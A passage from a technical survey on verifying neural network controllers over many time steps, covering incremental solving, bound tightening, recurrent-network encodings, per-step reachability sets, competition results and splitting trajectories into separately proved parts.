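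Checking whether all k steps go wrong fits the refinement condition best, because raising k only adds conditions and every learned clause remains valid. Amir and colleagues used this check in their proof that Aurora eventually lowers its sending rate. Since the window of k steps may begin anywhere, the clauses also hold when shifted by a step. But the smaller windows may give SAT answers, and a solver that finds a solution quickly learns few clauses.

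When Eén and Sörensson use k-induction for safety properties, they keep the final bad state fixed and add earlier safe steps before it, so here too each new query only adds conditions. For 11 of the 24 proved properties in their table, the series of induction queries finished within ten minutes only with incremental solving. Neural network verifiers that use k-induction might therefore benefit more from clause reuse than those that only unroll from the start set.

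### Reusing search trees, and the missing experiment

A verifier can also reuse the way it divided an earlier query into cases. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) does this when a network's weights change. It removes or changes splits in the old search tree that contributed little, then starts the new search from the leaves of the resulting tree instead of from a single node. The method assumes that both networks have the same ReLUs. An unrolled query with one more copy has additional ReLUs, but the old tree still covers every case, so starting from it could not produce a wrong answer.

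The saving is limited, though, because the solver must close every leaf again. A tree with n leaves has n − 1 inner nodes, so skipping the inner nodes saves just under half the work even if the old tree fits the new query perfectly. Leaves that the solver closed because of the bad state at step k will often need further splits at depth k + 1.

*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also reuses the proofs at the leaves. If the old query had a counterexample, the solver first looks for a new one in the same leaf. This method is also for networks whose weights have changed, and it helps less as the changes get larger.

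No published experiment appears to measure how much incremental solving helps when a neural network verifier increases the unrolling depth. Elsaleh and colleagues say that earlier work had not reused conflict clauses between runs of a complete branch-and-bound verifier, and their own queries don't involve time steps. The solver that Scheibler and colleagues used on the cart and pole may have kept clauses between depths, but their results compare encodings, not runs with and without reuse. *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* (2020) unrolls step by step, but each step is a loop iteration in the program that computes a network's output, not a controller's decision.

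## Carrying bounds forward through the unrolled query

A verifier can also shorten the search by computing bounds on every neuron before the search starts. All k copies stay in the query, and sound bounds exclude no real trajectory, so a complete verifier remains complete. If the bounds fix a ReLU's phase, the verifier replaces the ReLU with its input or with zero, and the solver doesn't have to try both phases. If the ReLU remains unstable, narrower bounds still tighten the relaxation, so the solver can close nodes earlier. Bounds derived only from the start set and the transitions remain valid when the query is unrolled further.

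### From intervals to exact ranges

In the earlier example x' = 1.5x − ReLU(x − 1), with start set [0.4, 0.64], interval arithmetic could not prove three of the first five ReLUs stable, although only the third is unstable. It lost precision because it treated the two occurrences of x as unrelated.

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss. It encloses each ReLU between two linear functions of its input and traces these functions back to the start set, combining terms along the way. It substitutes numerical bounds only at the end. CROWN, from which α,β-CROWN takes its name, is a widely used version.

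In the third copy, x lies between 0.9 and 1.44. The ReLU's output is therefore at least x − 1 and at most 0.815(x − 0.9), the straight line between its values at the two ends. Inserting both into the formula for the next state gives:

0.685x + 0.733 ≤ x' ≤ 0.5x + 1

Here x is 2.25 times the start state, because the first two copies each multiply the state by 1.5. The start set gives an exact range of [1.35, 1.72] for x'. The fourth and fifth ReLUs are therefore active, which leaves one unstable ReLU instead of three.

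Linear bounds aren't always exact. In the small recurrent network described earlier, the memory z stays at zero, but interval arithmetic raises its upper bound by 1 at every step. Linear bounds raise it by only 0.5, but that still makes the ReLU for z look unstable in every copy.

The verifier can get the exact range of a neuron's input by solving two MILPs over all the earlier copies, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. In the recurrent network, this shows that the input to the ReLU for z never exceeds zero, so the ReLU is always inactive. The verifier can use less computation by relaxing the MILPs to linear programs (LPs), which let phases take fractional values. For this network, the LPs give the same increase of 0.5 per step as the linear bounds.

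### What the bounds cost at greater depth

Interval arithmetic needs one pass through the unrolled query, so the computation is proportional to the depth. Linear bounds need more computation because the verifier traces every layer back through all the layers before it. A six-layer network unrolled for four steps has 24 layers, which require 276 passes from one layer to the previous one. Eight steps require 1,128, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the work.

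If we bound each neuron by solving an LP or MILP, both the number of problems and their size grow with depth. LPs remain manageable at greater depths, but the MILPs for the last copy can be nearly as hard as the original query. A compromise is to solve one layer at a time, using only the bounds on the layer before it. The amount of computation is then proportional to depth, but the bounds don't account for dependencies that span several layers.

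Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, compared these methods on a linear system with four state variables. They trained 100 controllers with six layers of ten ReLUs each and asked how far the system could move in a random direction within four steps, with a one-hour limit per query. The table also gives the time to compute bounds for a single evaluation of such a network. The gap is the difference, before any branching, between the relaxed query's answer and the true one. Solving times are averages over the queries that every method solved.

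| Bounds | Time for bounds, one evaluation | Time for bounds, four steps | Gap | Solving time | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.04 s | 0.03 s | 2,217,424% | 996 s | 76 |
| Linear (CROWN) | 0.02 s | 1.35 s | 463,992% | 933 s | 73 |
| Linear, optimised (α-CROWN) | 2.89 s | 65.2 s | 8,302% | 572 s | 82 |
| One layer at a time | 1.22 s | 1.65 s | 66,960% | 809 s | 76 |
| LP per neuron, big-M encoding | 0.67 s | 9.36 s | 5,016% | 423 s | 86 |
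| LP per neuron, tightest encoding tested | 3.35 s | 85.2 s | 3,134% | 272 s | 96 |
| MILP per neuron | 5.47 s | 1,126 s | 40% | 5.7 s | 100 |

Exact bounds made the final query about 175 times faster than interval bounds and let the solver finish all 100 queries. But computing them took 19 minutes on average, longer than the whole process with LP bounds. The time to compute exact bounds rose about 200-fold from one evaluation to four steps, compared with 14-fold for the simpler LPs. Exact bounds therefore shift much of the exponential computation from the final query to the calculation of the bounds.

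Exact bounds can still save time when the verifier is used to answer several questions about the same unrolled system, because it computes the bounds only once. At the average times in the table, exact bounds take less total time than the best LP bounds when there are four or more questions.

Modestly tighter bounds didn't reliably help. CROWN reduced the gap to about a fifth of the interval gap, but the solver finished three fewer queries. α-CROWN can in principle match the simpler LP bounds by adjusting the slopes of its linear functions, but in this test it took seven times as long and still ended with a larger gap.

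Sosnin and Tsay also tested controllers with one layer of 60 ReLUs. Over four steps, these have the same 240 ReLUs as the six-layer controllers but far fewer layers through which errors can build up. The solver finished all 100 queries with every kind of bound, taking 63 seconds on average with interval bounds. Computing exact bounds took 431 seconds, again much more time than they saved on a single query.

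Sosnin and Tsay found in a three-step example that only the exact bounds shrank, although a well-trained controller should contract the system. All the other bounds grew exponentially with depth, but the tighter ones grew much more slowly than interval bounds. Linear bounds were exact in the one-ReLU example only because it has a single state variable and a single ReLU per step.

A verifier can also compute bounds that are tighter than linear bounds but looser than exact ones. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN by default uses branch and bound to refine its bounds on a system's next state for up to 360 seconds, and users can set a shorter limit. Zhang and Xu considered solving two MILPs per neuron intractable for larger layers, so they used CROWN for their two-cart system. Their reachable sets were still exact, because loose bounds can only make the method keep unnecessary binary variables.

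### A smaller encoding for networks with memory

Bounds help most when the query has no redundant copies of the controller. RNSVerify, the tool by Akintunde and colleagues, reruns a recurrent controller over the whole history at every step, which takes t(t + 1)/2 evaluations over t steps. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) replaced this with a recursive MILP in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*.

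To build the constraints for step t, the method first builds those for step t − 1. It then adds variables for the new state and memory, and one set of equations that defines them in terms of the previous state and memory. At step 0, it only requires the state and memory to lie in their start sets. If the network has several recurrent layers, each has its own memory variables.

Each step therefore adds only one evaluation of the network, so ten steps need 10 evaluations instead of 55. A network with 64 recurrent ReLUs then contributes 640 ReLUs instead of 3,520, not counting those in the environment model. The result is still an exact unrolled query with one copy of the network per step. The 2023 paper contains no experiments, so the evidence on solver time comes from the later study by Hosseini and colleagues.

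### Bound propagation through time

That study adds two parts. The first, bound propagation through time, starts from the ranges of the initial state and memory. At each step, it uses interval or linear bounds to push these ranges through the controller and the environment model together, producing ranges for the next state and memory. If the final ranges satisfy the property, the proof is complete without a search. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", because an apparent violation may exist only in the over-approximation.

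In the small recurrent network, this method with interval arithmetic proves that z is at most 2 after two steps, but it does not prove that bound after three. For three steps, the tool passes the query to the recursive MILP.

The other part, adaptive splitting, simplifies that MILP by replacing every ReLU whose phase the ranges settle. In the example, the ReLU for y₂ disappears from every copy:

z = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂) + previous z)

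For three steps, adaptive splitting removes three of the nine ReLUs, and the solver proves the property by handling the other six.

The method passes only a separate range for each memory unit from one step to the next, so it loses any relation between the units. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) points out that such ranges include combinations of memory values that no real history can produce, and that the errors accumulate over long horizons. Marzari and Marchesini avoid the problem by sampling histories and estimating how often the controller misbehaves, which gives a statistical guarantee rather than a proof. In adaptive splitting, the extra combinations only leave more ReLUs unstable, because the MILP still keeps the exact relations between steps.

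### The lunar lander experiment

Hosseini and colleagues compared three methods on the simulated lunar lander, whose controller has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The query is whether the lander's tilt is always below a limit after exactly t steps, whatever the wind does. They tested limits of π/30, π/20 and π/10 on a 16-core workstation, with a timeout of 10,000 seconds. The table gives solver times in seconds for the π/20 limit.

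| Steps | RNSVerify | Recursive MILP | Recursive MILP with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 6.7 | under 0.1 |
| 2 | 210.5 | 13.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 437.1 | 27.1 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 1,725 | 55.0 | 37.4 |
| 5 | 7,972 | 80.4 | 49.6 |
| 6 | timeout | 99.7 | 72.3 |
| 7 | timeout | 159.9 | 99.2 |
| 8 | timeout | 393.9 | 287.4 |
| 9 | timeout | 946.8 | 475.7 |
| 10 | timeout | 2,241 | 553.3 |

At five steps, the recursive encoding alone was about 100 times faster than RNSVerify, and adding bounds made it another 1.6 times faster. Most of the speedup at that depth therefore comes from removing the repeated copies. The recursive MILP still has a copy for every step, so the comparison reflects the inefficiency of RNSVerify's encoding more than a limit of unrolling.

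The benefit of bounds increased with depth. Across the three tilt limits, the recursive MILP with bounds was 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the plain version at six steps and 3.5 to 4.1 times as fast at ten. Hosseini and colleagues describe the speed-up as around an order of magnitude at larger depths, which is more than their table shows. Between five and ten steps, solve time grew by an average factor of 1.8 to 1.9 per added step without bounds and 1.5 to 1.6 with them. If those rates continued, the plain version would reach 12 or 13 steps within the time limit, and the version with bounds would reach 16 or 17.

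Bounds alone settled queries only up to three steps. At three steps, they settled the query for a tilt limit of π/30 but not for the looser limits of π/20 and π/10. A proof that the tilt stays below π/30 would also prove both looser limits, so either the bounds showed that the lander exceeds π/30, or the table contains an error.

Solver time still grew steeply in the study's other tests. On a pendulum, with searches of up to 20 steps, bounds alone did not settle any query. With a two-layer controller of ten units per layer, verification timed out for three of the four target heights. In another test, two or four agents, each controlled by two recurrent layers of eight units, moved towards landmarks. Hosseini and colleagues report that solver time grew almost exponentially over nine steps.

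### Observations shared between copies

Some controllers take a history of observations as input, so consecutive inputs share observations, and the solver can also use this overlap to shrink the search. whiRL 2.0, a tool by Amir and colleagues, tightens the bounds on neurons and adds equalities between the shared observations. The inputs to five copies of Aurora have six observations in common. If the solver narrows the range of one of these during the search, the equalities narrow it in every copy.

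The equalities between copies also rule out combinations of ReLU phases. Suppose a controller sees the two most recent observations. One of its ReLUs is active when the newer observation exceeds 0.5, and another is active when the older one does. The newer observation in copy 1 becomes the older one in copy 2, so the first ReLU in copy 1 always has the same phase as the second ReLU in copy 2. Without the equality, the solver would have to consider four combinations of these two phases instead of two.

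However, the equalities don't settle either phase in this example before the search starts, and the same is true of Aurora. Its single hidden layer computes weighted sums of the observations, so interval arithmetic already gives the exact range of each ReLU's input for the permitted observations. The properties that Amir and colleagues proved set the same limits on every observation, so these ranges are identical in all the copies, with or without the equalities. The solver can narrow them further only by using the condition on Aurora's output or splitting the query into cases.

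Amir and colleagues report no run without either technique, so their proof times don't show how much each one contributes.

### ReLUs that no bound can settle

Even exact bounds leave a ReLU unstable if real trajectories reach both of its phases. In the tent map described earlier, this happens in every copy, so solving MILPs for each neuron would only add computation.

In the small recurrent network, exact bounds determine the phases of y₂ and z but not of y₁, so ten steps still contain ten unstable ReLUs. These ReLUs don't hinder verification here because z is zero whatever their phases are, but in another network the property could depend on all of them.

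When too many unstable ReLUs remain, Zhang and Xu propose giving each one the score −l·u/2, where l and u are the bounds on its input. This score is the area between the ReLU's graph and its relaxation. They describe the highest-scoring ReLUs exactly, up to a chosen limit, and relax the rest. On the two-cart system, a limit of nine gave the exact reachable sets for all four steps, while a limit of two gave larger sets that contain them. The relaxed version can raise false alarms, so it is no longer complete.

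The ranking also depends on good bounds. In the one-ReLU system, only the third ReLU is truly unstable, and it scores 0.022. With interval bounds, the fourth scores 0.052 and the fifth 0.89, although both are always active. If only one ReLU could be kept exact, the method would choose the fifth and relax the third.

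## Replacing the past by a simpler set after each step

Incremental solving and tighter bounds both leave k copies of the network in the query, while per-step abstraction needs only one. The verifier computes a set that contains every state the system can be in after one step, discards all information about how the system got there, and uses that set as the start set for the next step. This loses accuracy because the set usually also contains states that no trajectory reaches, and these lead to more surplus states in later steps.

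### One step at a time

The procedure begins with R(0) = S. At each step, the verifier looks for a set R(t+1) with a simple shape such that

E(x, N(x)) ∈ R(t+1) for every x ∈ R(t)

and checks whether R(t+1) overlaps the bad set B. If none of the sets R(1) to R(k) does, the system is safe for k steps. If one of them does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of surplus states.

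If the description of the set has a fixed size, every step is a problem of the same size. A box, for example, gives each of the p state variables a range, which always takes 2p numbers. Solver time then grows about linearly with the horizon. But later steps can take longer, because a looser set makes more ReLUs unstable.

Per-step abstraction can also prove safety for runs of any length. If R(t+1) lies inside R(t), no trajectory that enters R(t) ever leaves it, so R(t) is an invariant and the verifier can stop.

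The one-ReLU system from earlier, x' = 1.5x − ReLU(x − 1) with start set [0.4, 0.64], shows how a false alarm arises. The property that x stays below 2 holds at every step, because any state below 2 leads to another state below 2. But the interval range after three steps is [0.91, 2.16], so the verifier raises an alarm even though no real state exceeds 1.72 at that step. An unrolled query with three copies would return UNSAT.

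A verifier can respond to an alarm by computing more precisely. Zhang and colleagues did this for the recurrent network that judges the motion of dots. They passed exact polytopes forward up to some depth, then switched to approximate ones, and refined the approximation when it was too loose to prove the property. They report that the approximate sets were often tight enough, so the method needed few refinements.

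### Two sources of error

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) distinguish two kinds of error. One-step error arises within a step, mainly because the verifier loses the link between the state and the action. Multi-step error arises between steps, when the verifier replaces the resulting set with a simpler one.

The false alarm in the example comes entirely from one-step error. Interval arithmetic pairs the largest state with the smallest action, although the controller subtracts the most when the state is largest. A verifier that accounts for this dependence gets the exact range at every step, because the true set in this system is always an interval.

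To see multi-step error on its own, suppose that the verifier computes each step exactly but then rounds the result outwards to multiples of 0.3:

| Step | Exact result from the previous rounded set | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.6, 0.96] | [0.6, 1.2] |
| 2 | [0.9, 1.6] | [0.9, 1.8] |
| 3 | [1.35, 1.9] | [1.2, 2.1] |

This also raises a false alarm at step 3. Rounding to multiples of 0.25 would avoid it, because 2 would then lie on the edge of a cell and no state below 2 leads past 2.

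With more than one state variable, boxes cause multi-step error even without a grid, which is called the wrapping effect. For example, suppose a system rotates a square set by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has sides 1.41 times as long. After eight steps, the real set is back where it started, but the sides of the box are 16 times as long as at the start.

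### What each kind of set retains

A more detailed description reduces both errors but takes more computation. Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, call the representation a key factor in computational complexity and approximation error. The table compares the common choices.

| Set | Description | What it retains | How the description grows |
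|---|---|---|---|
| Box | a range for each variable | no relations between variables | fixed size |
| Template polytope | limits in a fixed list of directions | relations along those directions | fixed size |
| General polytope | any linear inequalities, or a list of corners | all linear relations between current variables | can grow at every step |
| Zonotope | a centre plus fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1 | linear links to earlier states, through shared factors | a new factor for each unstable ReLU |
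| Star set | like a zonotope, but the factors must also satisfy linear constraints | the same links, plus conditions on them | new constraints at every step |

An eight-sided template with edges at multiples of 45 degrees would describe the turning square exactly at every step. A zonotope or a star set would too, because turning the set only turns its vectors.

The third step of the one-ReLU system shows how shared factors work. A zonotope describes the incoming state as x = 1.17 + 0.27a, where a lies between −1 and 1. It approximates the action as 0.179 + 0.22a + 0.041b, where b is a new factor that covers the error. Because a appears in both expressions, most of it cancels in the next state:

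x' = 1.576 + 0.185a − 0.041b

This gives the range [1.35, 1.80], which is low enough to avoid the false alarm. A star set can add the constraints that the action is at least 0 and at least x − 1, which gives the exact range [1.35, 1.72].

In a recurrent network, star sets keep the link between successive memory states without a copy of the network for each step, but they can need more constraints with each step. Tran and colleagues calculate that after T steps, one star set can have up to T(n + c) + p constraints, where n is the number of memory units, c is the maximum number of constraints on each new input, and p is the number of outputs. Their exact method may also need exponentially many star sets. Their approximate method does not, and they report that it is 100 to 5,000 times faster than earlier tools, compared with 10 times for the exact method.

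All the sets in the table are convex, meaning they contain the straight line between any two of their points. A ReLU can bend a convex set into a non-convex one, so a single convex set may have to include surplus states. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) avoids this by using the hybrid zonotopes described earlier, but these gain two-valued variables as the horizon grows.

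### Unrolling a few steps between roundings

A verifier can combine the two approaches by unrolling m steps exactly, replacing the result with a simple set, and unrolling the next m steps from there. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes this compromise with boxes as the simple sets. This method can give overly loose sets because errors propagate, but it is often more tractable than one query for the whole horizon.

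Suppose that a one-step query takes one second, that each further copy triples the time, and that queries from later sets are no harder than those from the start set. A verifier that rounds after each step then needs 30 seconds to check every step up to step 30. With m = 3, each block requires queries of one, three and nine seconds, so ten blocks take 130 seconds. With m = 5, the total is about 12 minutes. Unrolling all 30 steps would take about three million years.

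Cai and colleagues tested the combination on controllers that take camera images as input. No equation describes every image a camera might record, so they replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates an image from the system's state and a few latent variables. These variables represent everything else that affects the image, such as the weather. A proof covers only the images the generator can produce, which may not include every image the real camera could record.

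Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the state space into a grid and select every cell that overlaps the start set.
2. From each selected cell, compute the states reachable after 1, 2, …, m steps. Each computation unrolls the image generator, the controller and the environment model together.
3. Round every result outwards to whole cells and check these cells for bad states.
4. Continue from the cells reached after m steps, and stop when they no longer change or the time limit is reached.

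The shorter computations in step 2 are necessary because a trajectory might enter the bad set between two roundings.

### Steering an aircraft on a taxiway

One test system steers an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. The state is the distance from the centre line and the heading error, and the controller makes one decision per second. The generated images have only 8 by 16 pixels, and the grid has 128 by 128 cells.

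The baseline is a method that Katz, Corso and colleagues published in 2022 (not the Katz who developed Reluplex). It computes the range of steering commands for a cell, then combines the largest heading error with the largest steering angle to find the largest possible next heading error. But the controller steers against the error, so these two values don't normally occur together, and this gives the baseline one-step error. It also has multi-step error because it rounds after every step.

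Cai and colleagues first tried to reduce the one-step error by adding the aircraft's equations of motion to the network as an extra layer and running α,β-CROWN. This failed because the equations contain the tangent of the steering angle, and the tool's initial bounds on that angle extended past 90 degrees, so the tangent had no finite bound. They switched to nnenum, which computes exact star sets for ReLU networks, and approximated the equations of motion with linear ones, bounding the error.

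Starting from a single cell, the baseline reached 55 cells after two steps, compared with 40 for m = 1 and 25 for m = 2. In the main experiment, the aircraft started up to 10 metres from the centre line with a heading error of up to 10 degrees. With every method, the set of reachable cells shrank for 22 to 26 seconds and then stopped changing.

| Method | Cells in the final set | Time for the whole grid |
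|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 661 | – |
| m = 1 | 383 | 51 hours |
| m = 2 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

Keeping the link between state and action removed 42% of the baseline's cells. Rounding half as often removed 37% of the remaining cells. Since the final set no longer changes, each of these results shows that the aircraft stays near the centre line indefinitely, at least with generated images. With m = 2, a query with two copies of the network was enough for an unlimited horizon.

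However, the second copy made the computation take 77 times as long, raising the average time per cell from about 11 seconds to more than 14 minutes. The times are totals for work done on several machines, so the ratio is approximate. Each extra step adds two latent variables and another copy of both networks, and nnenum's exact analysis must follow all the resulting cases.

A proof can succeed with the smaller sets where it would otherwise fail. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, the baseline and m = 1 failed to prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, while m = 2 succeeded. With the original grid and a less trained controller, only the baseline failed.

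### Emergency braking and the control rate

The other test system brakes a car as it approaches a stopped vehicle. Its state is the distance to that vehicle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres per second. A grid of 100 by 100 cells covers these ranges. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, and the controller makes 20 decisions per second.

The networks for this system are too large for exact star sets, and some of their activation functions are not ReLUs. Cai and colleagues therefore used α,β-CROWN to compute a box after each block of steps. This time they could add the equations of motion as a layer because the equations are linear.

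Working backwards from the collisions identified every cell that might lead to one. All other cells are provably safe for runs of any length. Simulations had already found collisions from 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. With a convolutional controller, a standard type of image network, unrolling one step (m = 1) proved none of the remaining cells safe, unrolling two steps proved 384 safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669 safe.

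With m = 1, the method could not prove even a nearly stationary car safe at the greatest distance. Each cell is 0.6 metres long, and a car moving at less than 0.3 metres per second covers at most 0.015 metres in one step. But a car near the edge of its cell can still cross into the next one. After rounding, the verifier has to assume the car may be anywhere in that cell, including at the far edge, so it can cross into another cell in the next step. In the abstraction, the car can therefore approach the obstacle at one cell per step, or 12 metres per second.

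Cai and colleagues then made the controller decide less often, which leaves fewer roundings per second:

| Decisions per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, m = 1 | Proved safe, m = 2 | Proved safe, m = 3 | Undecided after m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

(The paper's appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 decisions per second, but its main text agrees with this table.)

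A slower controller collided slightly more often in simulation, but the verifier could prove many more cells safe. The number of proved cells depends almost entirely on the physical time between roundings. Two steps at 20 decisions per second and one step at 10 both cover 0.1 seconds, and the verifier proved 384 and 390 cells safe, respectively. For 0.2 seconds, the corresponding numbers are 2,892 and 2,859. In this system, halving the control rate therefore helped about as much as adding a second copy of the network, but the proof then applies to a different controller.

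At 10 decisions per second, the total time rose from 125 GPU-hours for m = 1 to 169 for m = 2 and 374 for m = 3. The time grew much more slowly than in the taxiing experiment, probably because α,β-CROWN computed boxes instead of exact sets. A controller with transformer layers gave similar results at the same rate, with 390, 2,890 and 5,707 cells proved safe for m = 1, 2 and 3. Verifying it took 2,631 hours for m = 1 and 3,609 for m = 3.

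Cai and colleagues warn that the time could grow exponentially when the state has more than two variables. With four variables and 100 divisions of each, the grid would have 100 million cells. The convolutional controller needed 45 seconds per cell for m = 1, and at that rate the whole grid would take more than 140 GPU-years.

### Choosing when to form a new set

A verifier can also use a single box for all reachable states instead of the grid. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021), a tool for systems with nonlinear equations of motion, lets the user choose how often to form a new box. It encloses each nonlinear function, such as a sine, between two piecewise-linear ones so that a MILP solver can handle the whole loop. This enclosure makes even its unrolled queries slightly approximate.

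In a concrete step, OVERT finds the minimum and maximum of every state variable after one step and starts the next step from the resulting box. In a symbolic step, it keeps all the equations since the last reset and forms a box only at the end. The hybrid method resets to a box at chosen times, for example after steps 10, 20 and 25. It still computes one-step boxes between resets because it needs a range of states over which to enclose the nonlinear functions.

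Sidrane and colleagues compared the hybrid method with one-step boxes on a pendulum that starts at an angle between 1 and 1.2 radians and must stay above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps of 0.1 seconds. The hybrid method proved the property for two controllers, while the boxes were too loose to prove it for either. For the larger controller, with two layers of 50 ReLUs, the boxes took under four minutes and the hybrid method just under twelve. The advantage depends on the system, and in a cruise-control example with 55 steps, the hybrid sets were only modestly tighter.

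Sidrane and colleagues also ran NNV, which passes approximate star sets from step to step. On the smaller pendulum controller, NNV took 483 seconds and failed to prove the property, while OVERT's hybrid method proved it in 99 seconds. On a cart stabilised by a rotating weight, NNV was tracking nearly two million polytopes by step 8 and ran out of time after 12 hours. OVERT proved the cart's property for 15 steps in under four minutes. The comparison may understate what NNV can do, because it was designed for continuous-time systems and they had to add support for discrete steps.

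OVERT can also check directly whether a violation exists at each step, with all the copies since the start in one query and no resets. Surprisingly, this was faster than the hybrid method for the smaller pendulum controller, taking 77 seconds at a depth of 25. For the cart with a controller of three layers of 100 ReLUs, the time for 15 steps fell from more than 18 hours to less than 9 minutes. To form a box, the solver has to find the exact minimum and maximum of each state variable, whereas a direct query needs only a yes or no answer.

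These depths exceed those of most unrolled proofs described earlier. The search may have stayed manageable because the start sets are small and the one-step boxes supply bounds for the equations of motion at every depth. Per-step abstraction can therefore support an unrolled query as well as replace one.

### When a longer query gives tighter sets

Whether unrolling gives tighter sets than repeated rounding depends on the verifier. *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) compares recursive analysis, which forms a new set after every step, with one-shot analysis, which computes each set directly from the start set. In one example, a network that imitates an oscillator with two state variables, the one-shot box after two steps was looser than the recursive one when the verifier propagated linear bounds forward from the input.

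They then proved that one-shot analysis is never looser if the verifier describes each layer by its own constraints, with no auxiliary variables shared between layers. Linear programming, the backward linear bounds used by CROWN, and complete verifiers for ReLU networks all satisfy this condition. The proof uses the fact that any solution of the one-shot problem also solves the recursive one. The recursive problem permits extra solutions, in which the state at some step lies in the rounded set but doesn't match any real history.

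Chen and colleagues compared one-shot and recursive analysis on a cart and pole, using a network with two layers of 100 ReLUs that imitated the whole closed loop in steps of 0.05 seconds. They computed boxes by linear programming, without branching. The one-shot boxes remained informative for 30 steps, whereas the recursive boxes became too loose within 8. The first eight steps took 161.3 seconds to compute with one-shot analysis and 3.1 seconds with recursive analysis.

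They conclude that a verifier should unroll as many steps as its time and memory allow. The experiment doesn't fully support this advice, because it gave one-shot analysis 52 times as much computing time as recursive analysis. A recursive verifier could use that time to divide the start set into about 50 pieces, or to describe each set in more detail. In the oscillator example, increasing the number of sides from four to eight narrowed the gap between the two methods.

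A weak verifier also limits what unrolling can achieve. When Chen and colleagues used backward linear bounds on a version with disturbances at every step, the one-shot boxes were tighter for the first three steps, but after that both methods gave bounds too loose to be useful.

### Horizons in the 2026 competition

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results from an annual competition for tools that verify neural network controllers running in a loop with their environments. Four tools ran on the same hardware, and the controllers had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The environments evolve in continuous time, and the controller chooses a new action at fixed intervals.

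CORA passes polynomial zonotopes from step to step. These can also retain curved relations between variables. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach describe the motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error range, and combine them with linear bounds or zonotopes for the network. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes the controller acts continuously, so its results have no step count. The table gives the number of control decisions each property covers and the time each tool needed to prove it. A dash means the tool reported no result.

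| System | Time between decisions | Steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 1 s | 20 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 0.05 s | 20 | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Attitude control | 0.1 s | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 0.2 s | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
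| Robot navigation, robust training | 0.2 s | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 1 s | 40 | no proof | – | no proof |
| Cruise control | 0.1 s | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 0.2 s | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 0.1 s | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Cart and pole | 0.02 s | 500 | no proof | no proof | – |

Proofs over 20 to 50 steps are thus common, and many take only seconds. When the sets became too loose, the tools often divided the start set and analysed each piece. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor, which explains its long running time. For the navigation robot, it needed 640 pieces with standard training but only 25 with robust training, which trains the controller on sets of states instead of single states.

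The failures show that the horizon depends heavily on the size of the start set. CORA did prove the cart-and-pole property over all 500 steps after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property from ranges a hundredth as wide as required.

Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the cart and pole is difficult because its frequent control steps make the sets looser, which fits the results from the braking system. They attribute the failures on spacecraft docking to its nonlinear property, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Loose sets also contribute to these failures, since CORA's reachable set "explodes over time" and JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting velocities.

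The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several of them. With per-step abstraction, a faster tool cannot verify more steps if its sets are already too loose, unless it uses the saved time to compute tighter sets or divide the start set into more pieces.

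## Cutting a trajectory into parts proved separately

Per-step abstraction works through a trajectory in order, because the verifier computes each set from the previous one. The alternative is to choose a few intermediate sets in advance and prove the parts between them independently. The part before each intermediate set must end inside it, and the proof of the part after may assume only that the state starts there.

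Suppose a 20-step horizon has contracts C₁, C₂ and C₃ after steps 5, 10 and 15. The first query checks whether any trajectory from the start set can enter the bad set within five steps or lie outside C₁ after the fifth. The second and third queries check the same for the stretches from C₁ to C₂ and from C₂ to C₃. The fourth starts from C₃ and checks only for bad states. If all four return UNSAT, every trajectory from the start set passes through the three contracts, and the system is safe for 20 steps.

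### What the cuts save

If solver time is proportional to 3^k for a query of depth k, four queries of depth 5 take 4 × 3^5 = 972 units of time. A single query of depth 20 takes 3^20, or about 3.5 billion.

| Parts | Steps per part | Contracts to find | Solver time in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 3,486,784,401 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 118,098 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 972 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 90 |
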